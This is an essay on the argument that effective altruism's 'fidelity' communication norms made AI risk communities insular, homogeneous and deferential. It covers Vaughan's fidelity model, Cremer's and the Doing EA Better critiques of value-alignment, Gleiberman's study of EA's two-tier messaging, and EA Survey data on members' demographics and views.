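# The critique that fidelity norms made AI risk communities insular and deferential

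## Fidelity norms and the reasons given for them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of helping others. It emerged around 2010, mainly in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, and first became known to the public for donating to charities that fight global poverty. Many of its leading figures later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry especially about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects (critics dispute the second part of that definition). They came to rank advanced AI near the top of these risks, and EA donors were early funders of work on it.

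From about 2017, EA organisations preferred to spread complicated ideas, including AI risk, through long conversations, books and selected events rather than the mass media. A fidelity norm is a preference like this for channels that keep an idea's detail over channels that reach more people with a simplified version. Critics writing mainly between 2020 and 2023 argued that such norms helped to make the community insular, meaning that members relied on insiders for information, review and recruits and gave outsiders little weight. They also complained of deference, which means adopting a view because someone else holds it, without assessing the reasons oneself. A person's independent impression is what they would believe from the arguments alone, before adjusting for what others think. The terms groupthink and value-alignment also recur in the dispute. Groupthink is a group's drift to agreement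 because members withhold or discount doubts. Value-alignment here is how far a person shares a community's aims and outlook, and is unrelated to aligning AI systems.

The AI risk community consists of overlapping researchers, funders, forums and organisations concerned with catastrophe from advanced AI. Many have roots in EA or in the rationalist movement, which is centred on the forum LessWrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley is the oldest research group. The philosopher Nick Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford until it closed in 2024, and the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI). On the EA side, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences and supports local groups, 80,000 Hours gives career advice, Open Philanthropy has been the dominant funder, and the Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller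 grants. The community was tiny at first. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each, and Elon Musk had just given FLI $10 million to pass on to researchers.

### Vaughan's model

Kerry Vaughan set out the fidelity model for CEA in 2017. He began with the telephone game, in which children whisper a message down a line and it comes out garbled. Whispering copies a message poorly, writing it down works better, and forwarding an email is nearly perfect. Ways of spreading an idea also vary in how accurately they copy it.

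Vaughan thought EA's difficulty was a little different from the children's, because the audience usually did receive what someone had sent. But EA consists of many connected ideas, and a short format leaves out either some of the ideas or the qualifications on them, so people come away with something that resembles EA but isn't EA. His main example was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The full argument depends on who would otherwise fill the job, what the person is comparatively good at and several other things, and it had taken up a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page master's thesis. Newspapers turned it into headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan didn't call the interviews behind this coverage a mistake. They reached vastly more people than the philosophy paper, and the people who gave them had expected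 some distortion. But he doubted that cleverer framing could fix the problem.

He proposed judging a channel on four components:

- breadth: how many ideas it has room for
- depth: how much nuance each idea can keep
- environment: whether the audience is in a setting where people change their minds
- feedback: whether the speaker can notice misunderstandings and adapt

A heated political argument on Twitter fails on every count, while a long personal conversation or a conference lasting several days does well on all of them. Books are harder to classify, since an author can't see when a reader is confused, yet the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) favoured them. Vaughan reported that CEA had turned away from the mass media towards books and podcasts, put more effort into local groups and in-person events, and taken more interest in giving its ideas academic credibility. *Models of Community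 Building* lists the model among CEA's working tools and advises thinking about how to retain nuance "when using any platform", which is milder than a rule against some platforms.

### The case for holding back

Vaughan's case for accepting a smaller audience drew partly on an older model of how movements grow. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) describes people by their awareness, meaning how much they know about a movement, and their inclination, meaning how well disposed they are to it or would be if they knew more. Publicity raises awareness, while advocacy reaches fewer people and mostly improves inclination. If nearly everyone will support an idea once they hear it, as happened with taking lead out of consumer products, publicity just makes the good outcome arrive sooner. If the movement is heading for lasting controversy, as with abortion, its final size depends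 on how many people end up liking it, and rushing to publicize it can leave it smaller.

His worked example has a movement of 10,000 people that gains 10 a day and will level off at one million. A controversial opportunity would bring in 300 recruits, a month's growth, but put off 1% of the people who might ever join. That 1% is only 100 people at the current size, fewer than the 300 gained, but 10,000 at the plateau. Moving the growth curve forward by a month gains a month of work from the 990,000 people still to come, or roughly 82,000 person-years. Doing without 10,000 people for twenty years loses 200,000 person-years. The result is sensitive to small changes in attitude because the people who join a demanding movement come from the far tail of the population. If attitudes follow a normal distribution across a billion people, and joining requires one 3.8 standard deviations above the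 average, 72,000 people join. If the threshold drops to 3.7, another 35,000 join.

These are illustrations. Cotton-Barratt went on to put dollar values on EA's own growth (perhaps $300,000 for a new member and $150,000 for a noticeable improvement in one person's opinion), but said the numbers were "basically pulled out of my head". He also listed conditions under which awareness should come first, including that early work matters much more than late work. Anyone who expects dangerous AI soon has a reason to think that condition holds.

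The model doesn't by itself count against the mass media. Cotton-Barratt's own example of advocacy is a persuasive opinion piece in a newspaper. To argue against them, Vaughan had to add an empirical premise, that low-fidelity channels tend to raise awareness without raising inclination. He called this plausible, on the assumption that many people would like EA's ideas if they understood them. His argument depends heavily on that assumption, because a richer channel won't win the goodwill of people who already understand an idea and dislike it.

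When the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) applied the two models together, its staff also found that inclination was harder to shift than awareness. In a footnote to its summary, CEA says it therefore concentrated on informing people who were already well inclined, a kind of targeting the original article had hardly considered. This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but it also turns a theory about messages into a policy about who should hear them. Cotton-Barratt had moved in a similar direction by November 2017, when he added a foreword saying that large movements are harder to coordinate and that the ideal community for some problems might be quite small.

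Vaughan's other worry was dilution. EA calls a cause high-impact when there are strong arguments or evidence for it and it is large in scope, neglected and potentially solvable. Over time, he suggested, the phrase might come to mean only that some evidence exists and somebody has a plausible plan, until being an effective altruist implied little difference from ordinary charity. He said outright that he was uncertain whether this was a serious worry, and claimed only that, if it was, low-fidelity messages would make it much worse. (Carla Zoe Cremer, one of the movement's internal critics, later objected to the very talk of dilution.)

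*Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (Todd, 2018) gives the fullest statement of the third argument, that first impressions are hard to reverse. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, drew on work on EA in China and on his own regrets. 80,000 Hours had promoted earning to give early on, and years later people still took it for the organisation's main advice, despite repeated corrections. Articles stay online, and most readers never give a subject a second look. Todd called this "lock in". He wanted organisers to begin with person-to-person contact, build a community of about 100, and only then test written materials on people they already knew. He also argued that depth matters more than reach, because someone who puts in ten times the effort and works ten times as effectively has a hundred times the impact.

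The evidence here is mostly experience, and not only Todd's. Commenting on the same post, an organiser from the German-speaking community described the same trouble in Germany and Switzerland, where journalists kept asking about donations and quoting the philosopher Peter Singer's views on infanticide. Todd also cited a survey in which members named personal referral as the biggest single route into EA and the media as a comparatively small one. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because a survey of members can't count the people whom more coverage would have brought in or put off. An experiment could study how people are put off, and *Effective outreach* (rsturrock, 2021) proposed one but reported no results. In this randomised trial of "idea inoculation", some participants would read strong arguments for EA, some weak ones and some unrelated text, and the researchers would then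 measure how receptive each group was to EA's principles.

Misunderstandings also differ in how much damage they do. In 2020 the founder of a new Spanish charity for effective giving wrote on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that he had hired a PR agency despite the general reticence about the media. An anonymous commenter supported him and said that the article on fidelity had left out risk assessment. The commenter refers to that article as their own work, so this is very probably Vaughan. The comment argues that all ideas get garbled as they spread, but that effective giving is close to what people already believe and past attempts to promote it had caused no particular harm. On this view the right amount of caution depends on the idea, so the case for caution about AI risk needs a separate argument that garbling it is dangerous.

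### Fidelity, secrecy and reputation

People who advise against talking to a journalist may have different worries. Aird (2020), in *Memetic downside risks*, distinguished two of them. The first is an information hazard, Bostrom's term for a risk that arises from spreading true information. Giving the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen to one malicious person is dangerous even if the copy is perfect and goes no further. The second is distortion, where the harm comes from ideas changing as people repeat them, usually becoming simpler and more striking. Aird imagines an AI researcher who gives careful reasons for taking existential risk seriously. Readers then share a story with the headline "AI will cause extinction in next 20 years" and a picture of the Terminator, and respect for work on AI safety falls. Aird built on Vaughan's model and recommended high-fidelity methods, but admitted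 that many of his claims were speculative and that some people might already be too cautious.

A writer worried about distortion should publish more, giving the long version with its caveats, but one worried about information hazards should publish less, because more exact text is more hazardous. MIRI's later policy of keeping much of its research private fits the concern about information hazards.

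Reputation is a third motive. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, an article that 80,000 Hours announced in October 2018 and has since revised, treats it separately from sensitive information and lock-in. In one example, a person with a new idea visits every interested millionaire before thinking through the objections. The donors may understand the half-baked plan well, but they decline to fund it and are then less likely to meet anyone else with a similar one. The article's advice has mixed effects on openness. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who are in doubt share work privately with a specific group rather than post it, but it also says that work is probably fine to publish if a respected journal or other experts have approved it.

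The same article contains a reason to defer. Suppose ten people each estimate how much good a risky project would do, and their estimates are right on average but scattered. If everyone acts alone, the project goes ahead whenever the most optimistic of the ten favors it. Bostrom named this the unilateralist's curse, and the remedy is to hold back when most of one's colleagues disagree. Applied to outreach, this rule gives the settled opinion of a small field something close to a veto.

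### How far the norm reached AI risk

The clearest testimony on AI from the period is an August 2017 blog post, *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (Freitas-Groff, 2017). Freitas-Groff had asked whether AI safety efforts should include public outreach. The predominant view in the field, he reported, was that only research was useful for now and even outreach to elites should wait. People who answered him argued that nobody yet knew how to make AI safe, so there was little to ask of governments; that regulation might bind the ethical developers and leave AI development to the others; and that working on AI safety in 2017 was like working on climate change in 1900. Freitas-Groff wasn't persuaded, because he thought that friendly, careful outreach need not polarise anyone and that coordination among the main developers was already reasonable to ask for.

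This is one blogger's account of what others told him, but he treats the view as common knowledge, and it fits other evidence. The reasons are mostly about timing and the side effects of policy, and hardly any concern fidelity.

Caution about AI outreach also came before Vaughan's model. An early LessWrong post, *MIRI strategy*, complained that MIRI had never produced a pamphlet, blog post or video to persuade ordinary people that "unfriendly AI" was a serious concern. One reply warned that winning over Greenpeace supporters might tie the cause to luddites, a worry about reputation. MIRI announced in 2013 that it would do less outreach and more research. In 2016, it roughly estimated that its staff spent about six hours on research for every hour of outreach, and the outreach now involved more talking to AI groups than spreading ideas among intellectuals and futurists. The total amount of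 outreach was probably still rising, because interest in the subject had jumped.

By 2018, 80,000 Hours was explicitly warning newcomers that AI policy and strategy "might be the very riskiest" field it recommended, because people disputed the problem's legitimacy, the field had no established reputation and success was hard to measure. It said a typical novice's mistake is to learn of a dangerous technology and try to raise public alarm. Todd's post bears on AI less directly, and he made no separate argument about it. He wanted new materials to put emerging technologies and global catastrophic risks ahead of global health, and he pointed out that one possible Chinese translation of "existential risk" is very close to the name of a computer game.

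Funders could apply something like Vaughan's test and still fund a mass channel. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* grant report explains a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment. His own channel averaged about 20,000 views a video, and his appearances on the Computerphile channel often passed 100,000. The fund manager liked that Miles presented alignment as a technical problem, kept it out of politics, and didn't chase views at the expense of accuracy. Miles also checked with researchers at DeepMind and MIRI which concepts needed explaining, and the manager did not expect him "to take unilateral action in this domain". The manager was applying a fidelity norm, under which YouTube was acceptable for someone whom insiders trusted to get it right, and the concern about unilateral action reflects the unilateralist's curse.

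There is evidence on the other side. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, credits the first loud public warning to Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Tegmark in April 2014. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed within months. Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) records that the book became a New York Times best-seller, with favourable reviews in the Guardian, the Financial Times and the Economist, and that in about a decade the idea of an intelligence explosion had gone from crackpottery to something public intellectuals took seriously. Much of that change came through books and university institutes, channels Vaughan would have approved of, but the press coverage was also very wide. The restraint applied to campaigning, and nobody was keeping AI risk out of the newspapers.

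Later accounts from inside the community agree that it was habitually restrained. *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?*, an answer written for would-be advocates, describes the alignment community as historically "very cautious about outreach (possibly too much so)", for fear of creating a bad impression and attracting badly aimed mass attention. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports a worry that resembles the concern about dilution. The worry is that taking up ordinary concerns such as job losses would come at the expense of existential risk and might push it out of legislation altogether.

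### Objections from inside, and the change after 2022

The habit weakened in 2022. That August, Open Philanthropy was looking for bilingual people to translate web content, including on AI safety, into other languages. *Translating EA online content*, a September 2022 report on a German project, reversed Todd's argument. It said the public needed reliable, high-fidelity texts because press coverage of longtermism in Germany was mostly negative. A commenter on Todd's post had anticipated this in 2018, writing that if fidelity matters so much, translating good texts should be safer than leaving each country to invent its own version.

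*EA will likely get more attention soon*, a 2022 post on behalf of staff at CEA, Open Philanthropy and the Forethought Foundation, conceded that most EA organisations had sought little or no media coverage for several years, and that CEA's advice on journalists was mostly cautionary. It said this may have made sense for each organisation, but the movement had missed chances to explain itself and the public was confused about what EA was. Several organisations had by then hired a communications firm. On AI, a researcher answering the question *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* for public attention recalls moving from technical work to outreach during 2022, expecting a flood of interest. MIRI (2024) eventually made policy and outreach its priorities.

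The sharpest objection to the model within EA concerns social media and comes from an EA Forum contributor who had used such platforms for political and social campaigns for more than six years. The writer accepts nearly all of Vaughan's premises, including that Twitter is low-fidelity and that conversations and books should remain the main channels, but argues that organisations should still take part. People will discuss EA online whether or not its organisations do, and they will rely on second-hand impressions. In the writer's view, an official account that gives the best short version of the argument competes with those impressions and can lead some readers to the long version. The writer is therefore comparing a channel with what people will read there anyway, whereas Vaughan's four components compare it with better channels.

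*Revisiting EA's media policy* gives a small example of the downside. Its author was among a group who turned a journalist away at the front door of a hotel where people from the movement were staying. He published his article anyway, and the author suspects that its last paragraph took the place of a closer look at what people were doing inside. CEA had not pressured the group, as far as they knew, though it had published articles advising against engaging with journalists. The post also objects that the policy assumes a "Platonic ideal of EA", a finished doctrine that others can copy well or badly, whereas a much-admired forum post had described EA as a question. Todd unintentionally gave this objection some support. One of his reasons for not translating *Doing Good Better*, the movement's standard introduction, was that its focus on global health no longer matched what he and his colleagues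 thought most urgent.

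## The argument that controlled spread closes a community

Long conversations and selected events reach people whom members already know, or who have already struck an organiser as promising. The critics' case starts here. None of them sets out the whole of it in one place, but put together in its strongest form it runs roughly like this:

1. Organisers who rely on personal contact and receptive audiences mostly recruit people like themselves.
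2. People with a similar outlook find one another's reasoning easy to follow, so they trust it. Nobody has time to check everything, and they come to lean on the few who have thought about the subject longest.
3. Those few also decide on grants and jobs. They prefer applicants who already understand the ideas, and the next cohort resembles the last.
4. When an outsider objects, members have an explanation ready, which is that the outsider has only met a garbled version.
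5. Mistakes that everyone shares stay where they are, and the leaders go on choosing channels and audiences partly on the strength of them.

The argument doesn't assume bad faith, and most of the steps are sensible on their own. The fidelity norm matters most when outsiders object. Newspapers had garbled earning to give, so "they've misunderstood us" was often correct, which makes it hard to notice when it isn't. Feedback in Vaughan's model only helps the speaker correct the listener, and the model has no test for whether the listener can correct the speaker. A long conversation does allow for that, though less so when the speaker has picked the listener.

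Similarity matters because averaging people's estimates removes less error when they make the same mistakes. Suppose ten people estimate the same quantity, each with a typical error of 1. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has a typical error of about 0.32. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they read the same things and learned from the same people, the typical error is 0.74, and enlarging the group to a hundred only reduces it to 0.71. Shared errors don't show up as disagreement, so the group will feel more certain than it should. The remedy for the unilateralist's curse relies on colleagues being right on average, so a shared blind spot undermines that too.

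### Cremer's feedback model

Carla Zoe Cremer described the mechanism in most detail, in a 2020 essay for the EA Forum that drew on five years' experience of the movement. She begins by distinguishing three kinds of assumption that any movement carries. An explicit assumption is one that members have examined and consciously agreed on, and EA's main one is that people should maximise the expected value of what they do. An implicit assumption is one that a member knows to be one of several options but believes without proper examination. A mute assumption is one that its holder doesn't recognise as an assumption, and so never questions. Cremer suggested that many members share unexamined beliefs in technical fixes, in the supreme usefulness of intelligence and in change led by elites, but she left her argument for this to another post.

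The explicit assumption that every hour and dollar should achieve as much as possible creates a demand for value-alignment, because a team that agrees spends little time arguing about methods and norms. Cremer looked for a concise public definition of value-alignment and found none. Her impression was that someone counts as aligned once they have adopted enough of the community's values, methods, priorities, diet and in-jokes to pass some arbitrary threshold. Being aligned includes appreciating critical thinking, so a person can criticise EA and still count as aligned. She thought the community tolerated disagreement at the margins but not about its central beliefs.

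Cremer argued that homogeneity, hierarchy and esteem for intelligence then amplify the demand over time. Members resemble the founders, and one another, in age, education, gender and ethnicity. She took this as a hint that they also think alike, and added that in surveys they are far more consequentialist (judging acts by their results) than academic philosophers. She acknowledged that consequentialism might be correct, but selection, shared reading or groupthink could instead have produced the agreement.

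She used "hierarchy" to mean that a few central organisations funded projects, advised donors, coordinated local groups and set research agendas. People moved between funders and the organisations they funded, and leaders met each year at a selective forum but published little about it. She thought reputation in EA tracked how intelligent a person seemed, and she named a dozen men whom members admired to the point of fandom. AI safety had the highest standing of any cause because members considered it the hardest problem, one for the cleverest people. Members trusted these leaders most, ordinary members next, and outside academic experts least.

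The community loses feedback as a result. A member puzzled by a leader's decision may have spotted a mistake or may have misunderstood the reasoning, and speaking up risks looking slow. Small disagreements don't carry that risk, and they reassure everyone that the community welcomes criticism. People who feel out of place leave or never join. The community seriously investigates an outside critique only if an influential member finds it plausible, and a uniform group has fewer people who might. Unsure members defer to other members and regard this as humility.

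Cremer also described how extreme predictions could spread. People reasonably give some weight to their peers' views, so if members' peers are all in the movement, one member's extreme forecast moves everyone's estimates toward it. She was writing about forecasts in general, but AI risk is an obvious place to look for the effect.

She called these "observed tendencies, not consistent phenomena" and said that she didn't know how often they occurred. The data were too sparse to show how alike members' thinking was. She was fairly confident that the mechanism existed, but not about how strongly it operated in EA, and she accepted that too much diversity can also make a group dysfunctional. She therefore mainly proposed research to define value-alignment, measure how much of it the community has, and work out how much is useful. Other members had told her privately that they shared her worries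 but kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding. Their reports are useful, but people who confide in a critic, or read her draft, are not a random sample. Some of her evidence was thin. To show fandom, she cited admiring questions that members had put to the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of CEA, in an online question session. A commenter who agreed that hero-worship was a problem replied that these were just normal, nice things to say in that setting.

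Almost any response to criticism fits the model, a weakness that Cremer's caveats don't cover. If members ignore a critique, that counts as evidence of insularity, and if they welcome it, the critique is taken to be marginal. To test the model, somebody would have to say in advance which criticisms count as central.

### The anonymous critique of 2023

A group of about ten people, signing as ConcernedEAs, tried to draw that line in *Doing EA Better*, an essay of over 20,000 words posted on the EA Forum in January 2023. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had committed his wealth to EA, had collapsed two months earlier. But the group had written most of the text before the crash, after discussions in the summer of 2022, and some of them had been worried since 2017. Most of them worked on existential risk. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers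 and funding, and they warned that not every contributor agreed with every point. The forum's index page *criticism of effective altruism culture* lists 384 comments on the post.

The essay mainly argues that EA trains individuals to reason well but neglects how the community reasons as a group. It cites research on collective intelligence to argue that a community does better when it is diverse, egalitarian and open to many sources of information, and it describes EA as homogeneous, hierarchical and insular. On this basis, it also charges that many accepted beliefs in EA have surprisingly little support, that members ignore whole academic disciplines with relevant knowledge, that EA's priorities match the interests of its technology-industry donors suspiciously well, and that a small, unaccountable circle makes the big decisions.

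They also define value-alignment more bluntly than Cremer does. In practice, they write, it means the degree to which a person subscribes to "EA orthodoxy", which includes longtermism, utilitarianism, a habit of putting probabilities on beliefs and a particular approach to existential risk. Hardly any of this follows from wanting to do the most good. They add a step missing from Cremer's account, arguing that a culture that puts a number on everything tends to treat intellectual ability as a single scale, which makes it feel natural to defer to whoever seems to be at the top.

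The group says EA is very open to shallow critiques and remarkably resistant to deep ones. An example of a shallow critique is "We should rate intervention X 12% higher." A deep critique targets prominent figures or suggests that something fundamental is wrong, and it is often political or written in an outsider's style.

The definition helps, but it mixes what a criticism claims with who seems to be making it. John Halstead, an EA researcher, pointed out in a long reply that he had co-written a critique arguing that most of EA's spending had been highly suboptimal, and that the community had rewarded him for it. That critique is deep in its content, though Halstead was an insider. Another commenter, responding to an extract that the group posted separately as *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, asked whether any organisation could accept a deep critique without undermining itself, and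 compared it to the Catholic Church accepting that Jesus was not divine. The comparison is unfair because EA describes itself as asking how to do the most good, and such a movement ought to survive the discovery that AI risk, for example, is a poor answer.

Halstead also disputed the premise about diversity. He said much of the research is poor and some of it points the other way, including a paper that found that group performance depends mainly on members' individual intelligence. He noted that nobody who calls for diversity along "essentially all dimensions" asks EA to recruit more Trump supporters or religious fundamentalists, and that some very diverse communities reason worse than EA does. He had also worked in organisations that mixed EAs with other people, and found that the mix made the work much harder. These are good objections to the claim that more diversity is always better,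 but they are weaker against the narrower worry about correlated errors, because a team can share goals while disagreeing about the facts.

A commenter on the extract made nearly this distinction, arguing that being value-aligned with EA properly requires only that a person is willing to make some sacrifice to help others and thinks that helping more is better than helping less. Even a socialist who sabotages aid shipments would qualify if they sincerely believed this helped most and would stop if the facts persuaded them otherwise. If funders and employers selected people on that basis alone, the chain would break early, since such people could disagree about nearly everything to do with AI. But the commenter didn't dispute that people often use the term to mean agreement with the orthodoxy, and only called this a misuse. The argument therefore depends on how funders and employers apply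 the term.

### A public message and a core one

Unlike Cremer and the anonymous group, who wrote as insiders, Gleiberman studied the movement from outside, as a doctoral student in development policy at the University of Antwerp. For *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), she observed EA's online spaces for four years without taking part and collected more than 12,000 texts, of which she analysed 4,836. About a quarter of these (1,197) came from the EA Forum, LessWrong and Felicifia, a defunct forum for utilitarians. The rest included organisations' web pages, leaders' blogs, syllabuses and grant records, and she used web archives to recover deleted pages. She did no interviews, because CEA coached members on dealing with outsiders and she expected their forum posts to be more candid.

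Gleiberman argues that EA had two messages at once. The general public and new recruits heard about global poverty and charities backed by rigorous evidence. The "core" cared most about AI, existential risk and older transhumanist hopes of transforming humanity through technology. Phrases like "doing good" covered both. To newcomers, impartiality meant helping poor people in other countries, because distance in space doesn't matter morally. To the core, it meant mainly protecting future generations, because distance in time doesn't matter. "Evidence and reason" meant randomised trials to newcomers and expected-value calculations to the core. Since the words stayed the same, she argues, a recruit could move by small steps from malaria nets to superintelligence without noticing a break.

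Her best evidence is people saying so. In a 2011 Felicifia thread, a pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can, a group that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income, advised that the future 80,000 Hours should talk publicly about lives saved and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in 2015 that existential risk could not be the public face of EA, because only "sending money to Africa" was instantly recognisable as good. Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, agreed that supporters of AI charities should keep fairly quiet about them in public-facing spaces. Salon (2022) reported a milder case, in which MacAskill preferred a weak definition of longtermism partly because it was "intuitively attractive to a significant proportion of the wider public".

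Gleiberman places the fidelity model inside this history. CEA pictured its audience as a funnel, with many casual followers at the top and a few committed members who make EA their career at the bottom. From about 2013 to 2016 it focused on the top, through popular books, talks and newspaper columns. This brought in many people who liked effective giving but had no interest in the rest of EA. On her reading, the movement responded by adopting Vaughan's model to concentrate on people already predisposed to the core ideas. In 2018 CEA said it was focusing mostly on moving "contributors" into the "core".

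Much of the reply comes from members whom Gleiberman quotes. One came to EA for GiveWell's top charities, took several years to accept longtermism and "never felt duped", because EA had offered openness to changing causes from the start. If that experience is typical, people who moved from poverty to AI changed their minds after hearing more arguments, as a movement built on argument should expect. Others did feel misled. A member who attended a conference in Oxford in 2016 and agreed with its far-future focus still said, with some exaggeration, that the arrangement resembled "a conspiracy or a church". In 2017 the blogger Ozy Brennan told fellow members to stop being clever and name the cause they really thought best. Organisers' guides later advised mentioning AI early to avoid a bait and switch.

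Gleiberman's method can't show which experience was more common, because she chose texts partly for their authors' prominence and quotes them as illustrations, without counting how many members held each view. She shows convincingly that several influential people favoured a gentler public message, and that interest in existential risk was there from the beginning. A single strategy is harder to infer, since the same texts show members arguing about it in public. She also accepts that everyone involved sincerely believed they were doing good. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* retells her account with less restraint, describing the leaders as planning the tactic in old forum discussions.

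The paper seems to have reached EA by accident. The person who summarized it on the EA Forum, in *effective altruism and the strategic ambiguity of doing good*, came across it while searching for something unrelated and could find no earlier post about it. This only weakly supports the complaint about insularity, because few people anywhere read discussion papers.

### Where fidelity comes in

Of these critics, only Gleiberman names the fidelity model and says what she thinks it was for. Cremer never mentions it, but she quotes CEA on "dilution", which it defined as the danger that "an overly simplistic version of EA, or a less aligned group of individuals" might come to dominate the community. That definition is the nearest thing to a documentary link between fidelity and value-alignment, since CEA treated simplified ideas and less aligned people as a single danger. But Cremer criticizes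 value-alignment, along with hierarchy and the secrecy that trust in leaders allows. She complains, for example, that members assume confidential documents circulating among leaders contain the real justification for EA's priorities.

*Doing EA Better* mentions neither fidelity nor dilution. It criticises value-alignment, concentrated power and opaque decisions. Its closest criticisms of the communication norms are that CEA handles most media contact, that local organisers are told never to speak to the press, and that leaders treat EA's ideas as something to transmit and control from the top down. It also criticises members for reading too many blog posts and too few books, which is not a complaint about too much fidelity. These two texts describe EA as closed, but the claim that fidelity norms closed it is the reader's inference.

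Gleiberman's version of the link is also in tension with the fidelity model itself. A strict fidelity norm would forbid telling the public about malaria nets while meaning AI, and Vaughan himself complained of people who came away thinking that EA was about donating to GiveWell's charities. As written, his model is a remedy for the double message. Her argument works better as a claim about audiences, that organisers gave the full version to a few people they had picked while the simplified one kept circulating among everyone else.

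### The claims the argument needs

The whole argument succeeds only if each of the following claims is true. Critics may be right about only some of them. For instance, a community might defer far too much for reasons unrelated to its communication policy.

1. Organisations really did choose channels and audiences in the way described, and the people who joined were more alike than other methods would have made them. Likeness alone is weak evidence, because most small movements are fairly uniform.
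2. The likeness extended to beliefs that bear on AI risk, and was not limited to members' backgrounds or their wish to help others.
3. Members deferred to a few thinkers more than those thinkers' knowledge of the subject justified.
4. The same thinkers, or people close to them, controlled enough money, jobs and access to make serious disagreement costly.
5. Members dismissed good outside objections as misunderstandings, or never put their central claims in front of qualified outsiders at all.
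6. The community's judgement about AI suffered, in that it made or kept mistakes that a more open community would have caught. A closed group can still turn out to be right.
7. Fidelity norms did a substantial part of the damage, beyond what a handful of donors or the ordinary habits of a young movement would have done without them.

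## Whether recruitment and decisions were elitist

People who call effective altruism elitist usually mean either that it recruits from a narrow set of people, mostly young, white, male graduates of good universities, or that such a group has no right to decide for everyone which risks to humanity matter and what to do about them. Surveys can largely settle the complaint about recruitment. The complaint about legitimacy is partly moral and would stand even if recruitment had been perfectly fair, since any small body of experts is unrepresentative.

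### Who joined

The main evidence is the EA Survey, which began in 2014. Of the 2,078 respondents to the 2024 edition, 68.8% are men and 26.3% are women. Three quarters identify as white, and the median age is 31. About 70% place themselves on the left or centre-left and 4.5% on the right. A third live in the United States, 13.5% in Britain and 32% elsewhere in Europe. About 7% live in low- and middle-income countries.

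Some of these demographics are changing, but slowly. Men made up 75.9% of respondents in 2014, and their share has been roughly flat since 2018. The white share fell from 83.4% in 2018 to 75% in 2024. Women make up a larger share of recent joiners than of early ones, which could mean that recruitment has broadened or that women leave sooner.

There is no membership list to sample from, so these figures describe the people who chose to answer. They cover EA as a whole, with no separate breakdown for AI researchers or grantmakers. The most engaged members seem to be a narrower group than the membership as a whole. Most respondents live outside the big hubs, but 72% of those in Oxford put themselves in the top tier of engagement, compared with 24% in the United States.

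Rethink Charity analysed 2,513 valid responses to the 2019 survey and found that 94% had a degree or were working towards one. Among the 1,556 people who named their undergraduate university, 20% had attended one of the world's top 20, which is a heavy concentration, and more than one in seven had attended Oxford, Cambridge or an Ivy League school. In 2024, almost 30% of the 1,652 people who named a university had attended one in the top 25, and almost 80% one in the top 200. The two years aren't comparable, because the earlier figures leave out postgraduate study. The top 200 includes many large public universities, so the 80% figure sounds more exclusive than it is.

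Cremer had predicted that people who felt out of place would leave. The survey results are weak evidence that this happened among people on the political right. Of the 79 respondents on the right or centre-right in 2022, 67 (85%) didn't reappear in 2024, compared with 73% to 77% in each of the left, centre-left and centre groups. But the right-leaning group was small, and someone who skips a survey hasn't necessarily left the movement.

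### Whether they also thought alike

In *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* (2020), Cremer reported that 81% of EA respondents leaned towards consequentialism, against 23% of philosophers. Both figures match survey data. Rethink Charity gives 80.7% for 2019. The philosophers' figure matches the survey available when Cremer wrote, in which Bourget and Chalmers questioned 931 philosophers from 99 departments in 2009, as they explain in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023).

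PhilPapers repeated its survey in 2020 and let respondents endorse more than one theory. *Survey Results* put consequentialism at 31% of the 1,741 philosophers who answered the question, or 21% counting only those who endorsed nothing else. The site warns against comparing these results with 2009, but both figures are far below the 81% reported for EA. About a third of philosophers chose none of the three standard theories, so a fairer comparison would exclude such respondents from both groups. Cremer's figures would then be roughly 35% for philosophers and 89% for EA.

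The gap is real and very large, but it is weaker evidence of groupthink than it looks, because a movement devoted to doing the most good will naturally attract people who judge acts by their results. The gap also bears on only part of the case about AI. Consequentialists who count possible future lives will think extinction a greater loss than other people do, but consequentialism can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to cause it.

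Members look less uniform in their views on AI itself. Global health dominated the early surveys, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025), and AI risk has since caught up. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss report that about 70% of roughly 1,850 respondents wanted AI risk to be a top or near-top priority, and about as many wanted this for global health. On average, respondents would give 35% of EA's resources to longtermist causes, 37% to helping people in the near term and 24% to animals. They split into two camps on whether effects on the very long-term future matter most.

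Pedersen and Moss also found that gender and student status made only a marginal difference to how people divided the resources, and that ethnicity made no substantial difference. This counts somewhat against the idea that members worry about AI because they are white men, although a sample this uniform can't show what a far more varied membership would think. Engagement mattered much more. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term help for humans, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%. This gap is consistent with the critics' claim that people who disagree become less involved, but it is equally consistent with people being persuaded as they learn more.

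### Selective universities

Organisers did target selective universities. Around 2021, CEA concentrated its support for student groups on a few of them, including Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard and Stanford. The 2024 survey's analysts think this extra outreach partly explains why such universities appear so often in the survey.

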